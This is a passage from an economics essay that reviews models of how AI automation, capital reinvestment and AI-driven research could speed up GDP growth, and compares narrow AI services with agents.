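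Automating 50 percent of tasks in 20 years requires automating about 3.5 percent of the remaining tasks each year, and automating 90 percent requires about 11.5 percent. Jones and Tonetti estimate that US business has averaged 1.7 percent a year since 1950, and the computer industry 4.2 percent a year since 1987. Growth of 7 percent a year would therefore require automation throughout the economy at about twice the historical pace, and growth of 26 percent would require nearly three times the computer industry's pace.

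Windows on Theory considers a scenario in which the share of tasks AI can't do halves every six months, in line with the growth in the length of tasks AI systems can complete. An industry would go from 50 to 97 percent automated in two years. The post calls this assumption extremely aggressive because it ignores the time firms take to adopt what already works, and suggests that automating about 9 percent of the remaining tasks each year is perhaps more reasonable. At that slower pace, with free machines and an elasticity of 0.5, output would still grow about 21 percent a year.

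### Almost complete automation with ordinary growth

It is tempting to conclude that an economy in which machines do 99 percent of tasks must be growing very fast. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, show that it need not be. Their model of goods production has an elasticity below one, and machines aren't free: the economy has a limited stock of capital that it must spread over all the automated tasks. If machines do a share f of the tasks, output depends on two quantities:

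effective capital = f^(1/(s−1)) × K

effective labour = (1 − f)^(1/(s−1)) × L

The multiplier on labour is the formula from the worked example, and it rises with f. The multiplier on capital falls as f rises, because the same machines are spread over more tasks and each task gets fewer of them. So automation in this model makes labour more productive but reduces effective capital.

Aghion and colleagues then suppose that machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, at a pace that raises effective labour by 2 percent annually. The automated share of tasks approaches 100 percent, but growth settles at a steady rate. Capital's share of income rises from zero and levels off at about a third, so workers still receive about two-thirds even though they do a shrinking share of the tasks.

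Workers keep so much of the income because the prices of automated goods fall faster than the quantities people buy rise. The economist William Baumol noticed a version of this in 1967. Farming and manufacturing became far more productive than most services, so they shrank as a share of the economy while spending shifted to work that was hard to speed up. Households that once spent much of their income on food now spend it on things like childcare. In the model, automation causes this shift one task at a time.

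With an elasticity of 0.5, effective labour grows by 2 percent a year if machines take over about 1 percent of the remaining tasks annually. At that pace, they need roughly 70 years to take over half of the tasks. GDP could grow much as it does now throughout that period, even if new AI breakthroughs were reported every week.

Growth stays steady only if automation is not too fast relative to the rate of investment. Otherwise, capital's share goes to 100 percent and the model behaves very differently, because machines can then produce more machines without being limited by labor. Steady growth also requires automation to be the only kind of technical progress. When Aghion and colleagues add general progress of 2 percent a year and choose a pace of automation that keeps capital's share constant, growth keeps accelerating. So the model shows that near-complete automation can occur alongside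 ordinary growth, but it gives no particular reason to expect the two together.

### Automation since 1950

Jones and Tonetti try to measure how much of past growth came from automation. They had no existing data on which tasks machines did in which year, so they used OpenAI's Deep Research, an AI research tool, to list tasks that each industry had needed throughout the period and estimate how far machines had taken over each one. By these estimates, the automated share for US business as a whole rose from about a third in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023.

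These figures fit the simple formula surprisingly well. With the elasticity of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use, a fall in the remaining tasks from 67 to 19 percent should multiply effective labour by about 6. Their measure, which tracks output per worker adjusted for labour's share of income, rose by a factor of about 5.4. This implies, as the paper finds, that people have become little or no better at the tasks they still do. Jones and Tonetti suggest this is plausible because a college graduate without a computer is probably not much better at writing an essay or inverting a matrix now than in 1950.

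They also find that the gain from automation comes after a firm adopts the machine. A firm that is watching its costs replaces a clerk as soon as a machine is equally cheap, so it saves nothing at first. It gains later because the machine improves faster than the clerk. In US business, machines' productivity at their tasks rose at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's did at theirs. AI might also bring a large gain immediately, if a service is already far cheaper than the worker when it arrives.

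The most relevant result for narrow services comes from a thought experiment in which machines improve as they did after 1950 but never take over any task that people were still doing that year. At least 87 percent of TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared. Bottleneck tasks soon limit the gains from improving machines at tasks they already do, so most of the growth came from extending machines to more tasks.

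The task lists come from a language model, Deep Research, and Jones and Tonetti themselves call the measurement heroic. When they halve the pace of automation that Deep Research reported, the gap between machines and people in US business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. Lowering the elasticity from 0.3 to 0.1 reduces the lost growth from 87 percent to 57 percent. Raising it to 0.5 increases the loss to 134 percent, meaning that TFP would have fallen. Automation therefore remains important across these elasticities, but that result depends heavily on whether Deep Research has the history of American automation about right.

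### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti project the model forward under two sets of assumptions. In the cautious set, machines keep improving at the pace of US business as a whole. In the bolder set, machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, which is 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. In both sets, automation speeds up research, which then speeds up automation. For each set, they try three long-run outcomes: machines eventually do every task, people keep 3 percent of tasks forever, or the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it.

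| | Machines improve as in US business | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Growth later | 2.5% by 2075 | 6.1% in 2030, 9.6% in 2040 |
| If machines eventually do every task | Explosive growth, long after 2100 | Infinite income before 2060 |
| If people always keep 3 percent of tasks | Growth falls towards 0.5% | Growth falls towards 0.5% |

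In the cautious simulation, average income in 2060 is only 13 percent higher than if growth had never accelerated, and for about 75 years the growth figures are too similar across the three endings to show whether an explosion or a permanent slowdown is coming. In the bolder simulation, growth passes the 6 percent mark for rapid growth by about 2030, but it starts at 4.2 percent, roughly twice the actual US rate. That simulation is therefore more useful as an illustration of how fast growth could accelerate than as a description of the economy's current path.

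Jones and Tonetti assume that people get better at their own tasks at a rate of 0.5 percent, which they say they chose by introspection. If people keep 3 percent of tasks forever, that guess sets the growth rate of the whole economy in the very long run, however good the machines are at the other 97 percent.

Jones and Tonetti's paper is still preliminary, and its estimates have changed between versions. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites output only 4 percent higher by 2040, with signs of explosive growth some time after 2100. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), quotes 13 percent growth by 2040 for the fastest scenario, compared with 9.6 percent in the paper's March 2026 version. Bayesian Investor accepts much of the paper's reasoning but expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, on the view that automation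 will come sooner than Jones and Tonetti are willing to consider.

I think the disagreement is about how fast automation will proceed, and the bottleneck tasks are less in dispute than the titles of these pieces suggest. Jones (2026) writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that faster growth requires machines to take over the vast majority of weak links, which delays the large gains. Two people can use the same production function even if one expects that to take 15 years and the other 60. The historical pace of automation comes from a period when nearly every task needed its own machine or program. General models have made new services much cheaper to develop, which is a reason to expect a faster pace for work done on a computer, but a much weaker reason to expect it for physical work.

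### What we know about the elasticity

The elasticity between tasks is hard to measure, because nobody records prices and quantities for tasks. Jones and Tonetti infer it from the elasticity between capital and labour, which economists have estimated many times. Gechert and colleagues surveyed those estimates and found a mean of 0.3, while more recent estimates fall between 0.4 and 0.7. When wages rise, firms also hand more tasks to machines, which makes capital and labour look more interchangeable than the tasks are. So Jones and Tonetti treat these estimates as upper limits and use 0.3.

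Spending on computers further supports the view that computing does not easily replace other inputs. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms should be spending a growing share of income on it. Instead, the share of US business income that goes to computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. The price of computing fell faster than its use grew, as an elasticity of substitution below one predicts.

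Both kinds of evidence come from ordinary changes in wages and prices, in economies where people still did much of the work. Applying the estimates to a world where 90 percent of tasks cost almost nothing is a very long extrapolation. The elasticity might well be higher there, since a firm that spends most of its money on one task has a strong reason to redesign its product to avoid that task. Shops with self-checkout, for example, do without the cashier's conversation with the customer rather than automating it. But some services may be valuable because a person provides them, and redesigning those services can't remove the need for that person.

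Whether growth is rapid depends more on the share of tasks that AI services cover than on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, s. Even if tasks can't replace one another at all (s = 0), automating 90 percent of them multiplies output by ten if workers move to the remaining tasks. Over 20 years, that is growth of about 12 percent a year. With s at 0.3 growth is 18 percent a year, and at 0.5 it is 26 percent, so the elasticity determines whether growth is fast or explosive. If services cover only half of the tasks, the same three elasticities give growth of 3.5, 5 and 7 percent a year.

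### One service at a time

A single narrow service barely changes f. Even an excellent translation service removes translation as a limit on output but leaves all the other limits in place. Improving the service further adds almost nothing, just as better machines for the tasks of 1950 would have added little by themselves. Growth from narrow services therefore depends on how many different tasks they cover together, and a developer who wants to raise GDP should usually prefer a mediocre service for an uncovered task to a superb one for a task that is already nearly free.

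Narrow services can raise output substantially, though not without limit, even if they don't cover every task. If they covered 60 percent of tasks after 20 years, the machines were free, the elasticity of substitution between tasks was 0.5, and displaced workers moved to the remaining tasks, output would be about six times as high. That is growth of nearly 10 percent a year.

After the tasks that are easy to automate run out, people may keep some work for decades. Jones and Tonetti give examples: helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring an old building, running a kindergarten class, and negotiating a delicate business deal. Most of these resist automation because they involve physical work, trust or unpredictable places. An open-ended software agent would have nearly as much trouble with them as a narrow service would, so where these are the obstacles, giving up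 agents would slow growth only slightly.

Agency could matter more for tasks that are hard to specify or divide. Suppose that services can automate 90 percent of tasks and agents could automate 95 percent. The extra five points halve the remaining work, so with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the economy with agents eventually produces four times as much. If the transition takes 20 years, both economies grow quickly, at about 26 percent a year with services alone and 35 percent with agents. Approving what a service delivers is also a task, and if every service needs a person to do it, approval becomes a bottleneck too.

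## Growth through capital when machines do the work

Automating a task raises output once, but part of the extra output can pay for more machines. If machines can also build machines, this reinvestment can keep growth going after AI services have taken over the last task.

### Why capital runs out of steam while labour is scarce

As long as people do essential work, each extra machine adds less output than the one before. In the production function Y = A × K^0.3 × L^0.7, doubling the capital with the same workers raises output by only 23 percent but also doubles the amount of capital that wears out each year.

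Suppose a country invests 25 percent of its output, loses 5 percent of its capital to wear each year, and starts with capital worth three years of output. Investment is then 8.3 percent of the capital stock, so capital grows by 3.3 percent and output by about 1 percent. Because capital grows faster than output, investment shrinks relative to the stock it has to maintain. Growth ends when capital is worth five years of output, because investment then only replaces what wears out. By then, output is 24 percent higher than at the start. Doubling the investment rate would raise output by another 35 percent before growth ended again.

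In their review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised September 2025), Trammell and Korinek attribute sustained growth in rich countries to technology that has made labour about 2 percent more productive each year since the Industrial Revolution. They ask what happens if AI makes capital a close enough substitute for labour that capital alone can drive growth.

### When output is proportional to capital

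If machines can do every task in production, twice as many machines produce twice as much output, and the returns to capital no longer fall. Growth then follows a simple rule:

growth = saving rate × output per unit of capital − depreciation

The table keeps saving at 25 percent and depreciation at 5 percent.

| Capital stock is worth | Investment as a share of capital | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
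| 3 years of output | 8.3% | 3.3% |
| 1.5 years | 16.7% | 11.7% |
| About 0.7 years | 35% | 30% |

In the first row, machines do everything and the economy still grows at an ordinary rate, though unlike in the earlier example, growth continues indefinitely. Full automation is therefore not enough for rapid growth, because the machines must also be cheap relative to what they make. Trammell and Korinek interpret output per unit of capital as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year.

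Capital in this rule includes the machines that replace workers. Today's buildings and equipment produce as much as they do because people operate them. Replacing those people with expensive robots could raise the capital stock above three years of output, and growth would be zero if it reached five years. Cheap robots that work through the night would lower the capital stock relative to output, since each building and machine would produce more.

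If technology also keeps improving the machines, growth accelerates. Trammell and Korinek give the example of robots that double in number one year and triple the next. Higher returns might lead people to save more or less, but under standard assumptions saving can't fall fast enough to stop the acceleration. Workers' share of income falls towards zero, though their wages may rise or fall.

If a machine can do all human work at some fixed cost, and wages keep rising, the machine eventually becomes cheaper than the worker. The change can therefore happen without a breakthrough in the price of robots.

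### The price of a digital worker

Erdil and Besiroglu give three reasons to expect explosive growth: a larger AI workforce could speed up technological progress, the workforce itself could grow very quickly, and rapid automation could cause a large one-time jump in output. The second is the capital loop. In their model, part of saving buys ordinary capital and the rest buys digital workers. With no technological progress at all, output grows by at least 30 percent a year if

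cost of a digital worker ≤ (saving rate)^(10/7) × $150,000

At a saving rate of 20 percent, the limit is about $15,000. They estimate that a digital worker would cost about that much, assuming that the human brain performs 10^15 operations a second and that AI software could match its efficiency. Because they ignore depreciation, 30 percent growth with a 20 percent saving rate means that all capital, including digital workers, is worth only eight months of output.

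Growth is sensitive to the cost of a digital worker. In their equations, it is proportional to that cost raised to the power −0.7, which gives the following rates at a 20 percent saving rate.

| Assumption | Cost per worker | Growth before depreciation |
|---|---|---|
| Their estimate | $15,000 | 30% |
| A chip with three years of electricity | $37,500 | 16% |
| Their estimate plus a $100,000 robot | $115,000 | 7% |
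| A brain that does ten times as much computing | $150,000 | 6% |

The second row uses figures from a footnote in the same paper. A leading chip cost about $30,000, used another $30,000 of electricity over three years, and ran at about 1.6 times the brain's estimated speed. A digital worker that lasts three years would therefore cost $37,500, so $15,000 is closer to the price of one year's work. Depreciation also has to be subtracted from every figure in the table, and chips that last three years lose value much faster than buildings.

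Falling prices, by contrast, would speed up growth. Erdil and Besiroglu expect computing to become 10 to 100 times cheaper if it takes another 10 to 20 years to develop AI that can do all this work. The robots would then be the main expense. With free computing and a $100,000 robot for every worker, the equations give growth of about 8 percent, or 13 percent if only half of the workers need one. An industrial robot for jobs such as spot welding cost roughly $100,000 in 2015. A robot that could do a plumber's job might cost more, although mass production could make it cheaper.

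### What the services would have to cover

Narrow services that only worked on screens could not close this loop, because people or machines also have to mine and refine metals, run chip factories, pour concrete for power plants, lay cables, and assemble and repair robots.

However, the loop may not need to include the whole economy. Trammell and Korinek describe a case in which machines can make more machines without people, but consumer goods still require labour. Capital can then grow very fast. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in making consumer goods is one and capital's exponent is 0.3, capital growth of 30 percent a year raises consumption by about 8 percent a year. If the elasticity is below one, labour continues to limit consumption.

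Small gaps in the automation of machine-making also slow growth less than one might expect, at least at first. Suppose an economy would otherwise grow at 30 percent a year, but a fixed number of people still do work that accounts for 10 percent of costs, and the elasticity of substitution between their work and capital is 0.5. The capital stock reaches ten times its starting level in about ten and a half years, when its growth has slowed to 13 percent a year and output is five times its starting level. Capital stops growing at 61 times its starting level. Even if machine-making were not fully automated, the economy could therefore grow very fast for a decade before the remaining human work became a serious limit.

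Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, offers a way to decide which gaps matter. Work is a bottleneck if output can't keep growing without either more of it or an unlimited rise in its value. Energy production, logistics and maintaining infrastructure are his likely examples. Other work is supplementary, perhaps including hospitality, crafts and customer support, because the economy can keep growing while the amount of it stays fixed. He shows that if AI can do all work at some finite computing cost, and computing power keeps growing, machines eventually do all the bottleneck work. Output then becomes

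Y = A × (computing power + computing needed to replicate human labour)

if one leaves aside supplementary work that only people do. Since the second term is fixed, output eventually grows as fast as computing power.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo, point out that growth requires even less automation than this. Machines need only be able to do some set of tasks whose expansion can raise output indefinitely, even if AI never learns to do the rest. Narrow services could therefore leave courtrooms and restaurants to people, but they would still have to do physical work. Restrepo assumes that computers can control whatever machines such work requires, and where necessary he counts energy as part of computing power.

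He also takes the growth of computing power as given. His figures imply that it grew by about 29 percent a year between 1980 and 2007 and faster since then, so an economy that kept pace would be growing explosively. But computing power could grow that fast because chips became much cheaper and the industry was small enough to draw workers, electricity and materials from the rest of the economy. Trammell and Korinek put spending on information-processing equipment at less than 2 percent of US GDP. Once computers and robots make up most of the capital stock, they can multiply only as fast as saving and their price allow, so the growth rule applies again.

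### What Epoch's simulation assumes and finds

*GATE*, a model by the research group Epoch AI, lets investment, computing and automation affect one another. Investment buys chips and research into better hardware and software. Some of the computing trains AI systems that can do more tasks, and the rest runs digital workers, which produce output together with people and ordinary capital. Part of that output is reinvested in AI. In the model, expanding the capital stock quickly costs more than expanding it slowly, and users can add a fixed input such as land.

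Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that growth in the default simulation may exceed 20 percent a year when AI can do 30 percent of tasks. Growth above 30 percent a year requires AI that can do roughly 50 to 70 percent of tasks.

These rates depend on how quickly automation happens. The default elasticity between tasks is about 0.6. With that value, the formula for automated tasks implies that automating 30 percent of tasks multiplies output by only about 2.5, even if the machines are free and all the displaced workers move to other tasks. That is growth of 20 percent a year if spread over five years, but only 3 percent a year over 30 years. Investment in other capital would add some growth in either case.

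Automation is so fast in the simulation because investment is so high. A single planner decides how to invest the world's output, and in 2025 it puts about $25 trillion into AI. Potlogea and Ho compare this with the $500 billion committed to Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. They also call the simulation's forecast of 23 percent growth in 2027 extremely unlikely, and are not sure why its investment is so much higher than what they observe.

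Their more cautious version assumes that AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, that investors see an even chance that AI will never get beyond 30 percent of tasks, and that displaced workers do not move to other tasks. Growth is then 12 percent when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, and it still becomes explosive around full automation.

But neither version tests the physical part of the loop. According to its announcement, *GATE* assumes that software can perfectly replace people in every task, though many tasks would also need robots. The model does not separate manual from cognitive tasks, and it represents shortages of electricity or chip factories only through the general cost of expanding quickly. It also leaves out technological progress outside AI, which would raise growth. Epoch AI says in its guide to the model that the quantitative predictions are much less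 reliable than the broad patterns.

### Chips, energy and robots

Chips are the fastest-growing part of the loop. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, if AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain. That capacity has doubled about every ten months for six years. At that pace, it would match the US labour force of 165 million in a little over three years.

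Whether this can continue depends partly on how much further chips can improve. Thompson and colleagues show that annual performance gains for ordinary processors fell from 52 percent in 1994–2003 to 4 percent in 2015–2018. The parallel chips used for AI have kept improving for longer, but they face the same physical limits. If both chips and software stopped improving, more computing would require proportionally more spending. The loop could continue, but better computing would no longer speed it up.

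Energy and land seem to leave much more room for growth. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that humanity uses about a thousandth of the energy that reaches Earth from the sun, while Trammell and Korinek put the share below one five-thousandth. Built-up areas cover only about 1.5 percent of habitable land. If output needed land and energy in fixed proportion, it could still grow about 67-fold, which takes about 16 years at 30 percent a year. These limits apply to the eventual size of the economy and are little guide to how quickly anyone can build solar farms and transmission lines.

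Natural resources can also slow growth long before they run out. In another model that Trammell and Korinek review, machines can do all human work, and land and other fixed resources receive 5 percent of income. Capital accumulation alone cannot sustain growth in this model, but it multiplies the effect of technological progress. TFP growth of 1 percent a year, which is no faster than usual in rich countries, produces steady output growth of 20 percent a year, compared with 1.5 percent in an economy where capital receives a third of income.

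The evidence is weakest for robots. Trammell and Korinek report that an examination of the supply chains for robots and computer equipment found little sign so far of explosive growth driven by machines making machines. This doesn't rule out such growth later, because it can't start until machines do nearly all the work in those supply chains. But it does mean that growth in AI chips still depends on factories, power plants and construction sites that people build and run.

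### Copying a service

The loop does not need agents with a drive to expand, although people sometimes describe it as machines that reproduce themselves. In the models, the whole industrial system reproduces. A robot factory fills an order for a thousand robots, and some of those robots work in mines and chip factories. Each order can have a budget, a specification and a delivery date, and savers and firms decide whether to place another.

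Erdil and Besiroglu stress that developers can train an AI system once and then run many copies, which they cannot do with a human worker. This applies to a translation service as much as to an agent, and every copy of either needs computing power. The loop runs faster with narrow services if they use less computing power than an agent for the same job, and more slowly if splitting up the work takes a lot of extra computing.

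Repairs and construction would still need systems that choose their own steps, because each job is a little different. A robot that fixes one burst pipe and then stops is a bounded agent, much like a self-driving taxi. The loop requires systems with enough freedom to deal with surprises within each job, but they don't need goals that outlast it.

Erdil and Besiroglu do see one way avoiding agency could slow growth. If people kept important decisions for themselves because they worried about misaligned AI, human decision-making could become the bottleneck. They think this could prevent explosive growth if a quarter of tasks remained with people and the elasticity of substitution were about a third. By the formula for automated tasks, output would then rise at most eightfold, even if machines were free and workers could move to the remaining tasks. Over 20 years, that would be growth of 11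 percent a year.

### The case for slower growth

In *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction*, an essay published by the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, Rinehart (2024) accepts that human-level AI will probably arrive in his lifetime but doubts that it will be adopted fast enough to cause explosive growth. Electricity came into use in the 1890s and overtook steam around 1920, but the transition was not complete until the 1940s. Automatic machines took nearly a century to replace hand-operated telephone switchboards. He argues that explosive growth would require data centres that need no time for permits and firms that change their methods immediately.

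He also quotes the economist Matt Clancy, who debated explosive growth with Besiroglu in the magazine *Asterisk*. Clancy observes that a decade of 20 percent growth would bring about 90 years' worth of ordinary progress. He doubts that the simplifications in economists' models, which do little harm under familiar conditions, would still be harmless under such different ones.

This is a good reason to distrust precise forecasts, though it applies equally to confident predictions that growth will stay near 2 percent. Delays are a more specific objection, which Erdil and Besiroglu partly answer. When they add a lag of a few years between investment and new capacity, predicted growth falls only slightly. They also point to China, which sustained growth of around 10 percent a year and briefly reached 15 percent, so its capital stock must have been expanding quickly too. But a smooth lag understates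 the effect of a planning dispute, which can stop a project altogether.

Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that regulation is unlikely to hold back something as valuable as AI for decades. They cite England's attempt to keep its industrial machinery at home. England banned the export of machines and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers got both out, and by the 1840s the government had given up. The example is more convincing for software than for the physical part of the loop, because power plants are too conspicuous to smuggle.

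Automation itself may also be slow, especially for physical work, which Erdil and Besiroglu consider one of the better arguments against explosive growth. They imagine output rising ten-thousandfold over 80 years. If that growth were even, it would be 12 percent a year, which is still rapid but well short of 30 percent.

The sceptics' case is therefore much stronger against explosive growth than against rapid growth. Suppose a power plant takes five years to build. At 30 percent growth, the economy will be nearly four times as large when the plant opens as when it was ordered, so planners must order capacity for an economy most of which does not exist yet. At 6 percent, the economy will be only about a third larger, which is a difficult but familiar planning problem.

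## Growth through research done by AI services

Reinvestment can multiply existing kinds of machines, but someone has to invent better ones. In most growth models, lasting growth in income per person comes from new ideas. If a country doubles both its workers and its machines, output roughly doubles and income per person stays the same. But any number of people can use the same idea at once. Once an engineer designs a stronger bracket, every factory in the world can make it from the same drawing.

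Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, compare AI with three older inventions. The light bulb raised productivity until every workplace had one, and then its effect on growth ended. The electric dynamo raised growth for longer because it led to other improvements, such as factories where machines no longer all had to run from one system of belts. The compound microscope made research more efficient, and Baily and colleagues expect inventions like it to raise growth for a sustained period. A translation service resembles the light bulb, while a service that predicts protein structures resembles the microscope.

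### The ideas production function

Whether a better research tool raises growth permanently depends on how hard the next idea is to find. Economists describe this with an ideas production function:

new knowledge per year = constant × (research effort)^b × (existing knowledge)^p

The exponent b measures how much extra effort helps. If b is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as many discoveries. If b is lower, they make less than twice as many, because some of them duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. The exponent p measures how past discoveries affect new ones. It is positive if old discoveries make new ones easier, and negative if the easy discoveries have already been made.

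The growth rate of knowledge is new knowledge divided by existing knowledge. If p is below 1, growth slows as knowledge accumulates, unless research effort keeps rising. Aghion and colleagues show that a single improvement in research tools then has only a level effect. It raises growth for a while, but the tools have to keep improving for growth to stay higher. One improvement raises growth permanently only if p equals 1.

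In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom and colleagues compared productivity growth with growth in research effort. Trammell and Korinek report Bloom and colleagues' estimate of the ratio b/(1 − p) as about one third, which means research effort has to grow by about 3 percent a year to keep productivity growing by 1 percent a year.

Ekerdt and Wu (2024) think ideas are getting harder to find, but more slowly than this. They argue that as research has employed a larger share of the population, the average ability of researchers has fallen, so effective research effort has grown less than the number of researchers. After adjusting for this, they estimate that the ratio of productivity growth to growth in research effort is about three fifths, so productivity growth of 1 percent a year requires research effort to grow by only 1.7 percent a year.

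AI services would avoid the decline in ability, since a developer can copy the best service as many times as the available computing power allows. But neither estimate shows how quickly extra effort would produce results. The ratio could be one third because b and 1 − p are both large or both small, and Bloom and colleagues could not tell which. Some economists explain the same history with a ceiling on growth that no amount of parallel effort can exceed, perhaps because experiments must be done in sequence. If they are right, automating research would bring growth closer to the ceiling but not above it.

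### Research as a set of tasks

Drexler expected AI services to take over AI research one task at a time. These tasks include inventing training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for network designs and designing chips. They are only loosely connected, and none requires competence at everything. AI developers were already using AI to search for network designs when he wrote.

In Drexler's account, AI services can improve as a group without any single system having to improve itself. One service finds a better training method, others test it, and developers use it to build the next version of many services, including the one that found it. Each released version stays fixed. He therefore regarded agents as useful products of AI research, but not as necessary for doing it.

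He also argued that people could stay in charge without slowing the work. He distinguished three roles for people: doing some of the research (participation), setting goals and assessing results (guidance), and watching for signs of danger (monitoring). Participation can delay each round of research, but guidance and monitoring need not, because people can do both while the research continues.

If a round of experiments takes a week and a committee reviews the goals every three months, the services can complete 13 rounds between meetings. But if a person has to choose which result to pursue after every round, that person is taking part in the research, even if their title is supervisor. Researchers call the ability to make such choices well "research taste". *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), which models how AI may speed up AI research, lists taste and vision among the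 things it does not yet model.

Drexler made this argument only for basic AI technology, such as algorithms and training methods. He expected applications to need much more human involvement because they affect the world directly. GDP growth depends on those applications, so a fast research loop could produce new methods faster than people turn them into products.

### When feedback accelerates

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a loop in which better AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which then produces still better AI systems. Older technologies had similar loops. For example, better chips run better tools for designing chips. The ideas production function shows when such a loop speeds up.

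Let "existing knowledge" now mean the quality of AI software. Suppose AI does a share f of research tasks and people do the rest, the amount of computing power and the number of researchers stay fixed, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one (the Cobb-Douglas case). Research effort is then

effort = (software quality × computing power)^f × (human researchers)^(1 − f)

If software quality doubles, research effort rises by a factor of 2^f. New knowledge per year rises by a factor of 2^(b×f) because of the extra effort and by a further 2^p because there is more knowledge to build on. To keep the growth rate the same, new knowledge per year also has to double. Growth therefore speeds up only if

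b × f + p > 1

With b = 1 and p = 0.45, growth speeds up only if f, the share of tasks AI does, exceeds 55 percent. If AI does 40 percent of the tasks, each doubling of software quality multiplies new knowledge per year by 1.8, so the growth rate falls by about 10 percent. If AI does 80 percent, the factor is 2.4 and the growth rate rises by about 19 percent. If p is zero or negative and b is at most 1, growth can't speed up even if AI does every task.

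Equivalently, f must exceed 1 divided by the ratio b/(1 − p). Trammell and Korinek collect estimates of this ratio for several fields. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that progress in each field increases research effort on the automated tasks by the same proportion. In the whole economy, this happens because higher productivity pays for more research machines.

| Field | b/(1 − p) | Share of research tasks that AI must do |
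|---|---|---|
| Whole economy, Bloom and colleagues | About 1/3 | No share is enough |
| Whole economy, Ekerdt and Wu | About 3/5 | No share is enough |
| AI software | Above 1 | Some share below 100% |
| Example with b = 1, p = 0.45 | 1.8 | More than 55% |
| Semiconductors | About 5 | More than 20% |

The figures for AI software and semiconductors are probably too high. Eth and Davidson (2025) found that the computation needed for many AI capabilities has roughly halved each year, while the number of AI researchers has grown a little more slowly than efficiency has. But researchers have also had more computing power for experiments. If that contributed to the progress, research effort has grown faster than the number of researchers, and the true ratio is lower. Similarly, the semiconductor estimate assumes that the industry gained nothing from research done elsewhere.

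Even when growth speeds up, it may do so slowly. In the example where AI does 80 percent of research tasks, if software quality starts out doubling about once a year, the next doubling takes 11 months, the one after that takes nine, and the growth rate becomes infinite in under six years. If AI does 60 percent of the tasks, the growth rate takes about 14 years to double. If the same equation with f at 80 percent described productivity in the whole economy, and growth started at 1 percent a year, it would take 200 years to reach 2 percent.

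Aghion and colleagues distinguish growth that keeps rising but stays finite at every date from growth that would make output infinite by a particular date. Infinite output is impossible, so a model with that result shows only that the feedback loop keeps strengthening until something outside the model stops it.

Automation that does not meet the condition still raises growth if human effort keeps growing. If the population grows by 1 percent a year, Trammell and Korinek's formulas with Bloom and colleagues' ratio give long-run growth of 0.33 percent a year without automation and 0.5 percent if machines do all research. With Ekerdt and Wu's ratio, the same automation raises growth from 0.6 percent to 1.5 percent.

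### The research tasks that people keep

The condition assumes that abundant automated work can substitute fairly well for scarce human work. If the elasticity of substitution between research tasks is below one, the remaining human tasks eventually limit progress, just as bottleneck tasks limit output in the rest of the economy. For example, a service that proposes a thousand experiments an hour doesn't help much if the laboratory can run only ten a week.

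Aghion and colleagues regard an elasticity below one as the natural case for research. If it were above one, people would not be essential to research, and the ordinary accumulation of machines could already have caused explosive growth without AI.

In their model, research can still drive steady growth if machines keep taking over a constant fraction of the remaining research tasks each year. A fixed number of researchers then concentrates on fewer and fewer tasks, so effective research effort rises as if their numbers were growing. Productivity grows at that rate times b/(1 − p). The next table assumes plentiful machines, a constant number of researchers and an elasticity of 0.5. It uses Jones and Tonetti's estimates of the pace of automation in US business and in the computer industry, and the pace that would automate 90 percent of tasks in 20 years.

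| Remaining research tasks automated per year | Productivity growth, Bloom and colleagues' ratio | Productivity growth, Ekerdt and Wu's ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (US business since 1950) | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| 4.2% (computer industry since 1987) | 2.9% | 5.3% |
| About 11% (90 percent in 20 years) | 8.0% | 15% |

Services would have to take over about 8 percent of the remaining research tasks each year to reach 6 percent growth through research alone, using Bloom and colleagues' ratio, or about 5 percent using Ekerdt and Wu's. Improving services at the tasks they already do would not be enough. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) criticises earlier models of AI progress for not distinguishing greater efficiency (doing the same research tasks with less computing power) from greater capability (being able to do more of the tasks). The paper derives conditions for acceleration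 from the speed at which AI research is being automated, which is observable today, whereas earlier papers started by assuming complete automation.

Growth can also be fast for decades without any lasting feedback. Suppose services take over 90 percent of research tasks, machines are practically free, and researchers move to the remaining tasks. With an elasticity of 0.5, research effort rises a hundredfold. If productivity was growing by 1 percent a year, b is 1, and Bloom and colleagues' ratio holds, productivity reaches 2.5 times its starting level in five years and 3.9 times in 20. Growth averages 7 percent a year over the 20 years but falls below 2 percent by the end. With Ekerdt and Wu's ratio, productivity reaches 8.3 times its starting level in 20 years.

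This result depends heavily on b. If b is 0.5 and Bloom and colleagues' ratio stays the same, productivity rises only 2.5-fold in 20 years, or less than 5 percent a year. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* disputes the standard assumption that b is constant, meaning that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there are. The essay argues that extra researchers help only as long as people can divide the work into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results. It still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, though perhaps a later one.

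Drexler's design depends on the same ability to divide work. Trammell and Korinek suggest that b could be higher for AI than for people, because AI developers can build larger, well-integrated systems, while human researchers have separate brains and communicate slowly. If much of the advantage comes from integration, a collection of narrow services might get less of it than one large system.

### Loops that strengthen each other

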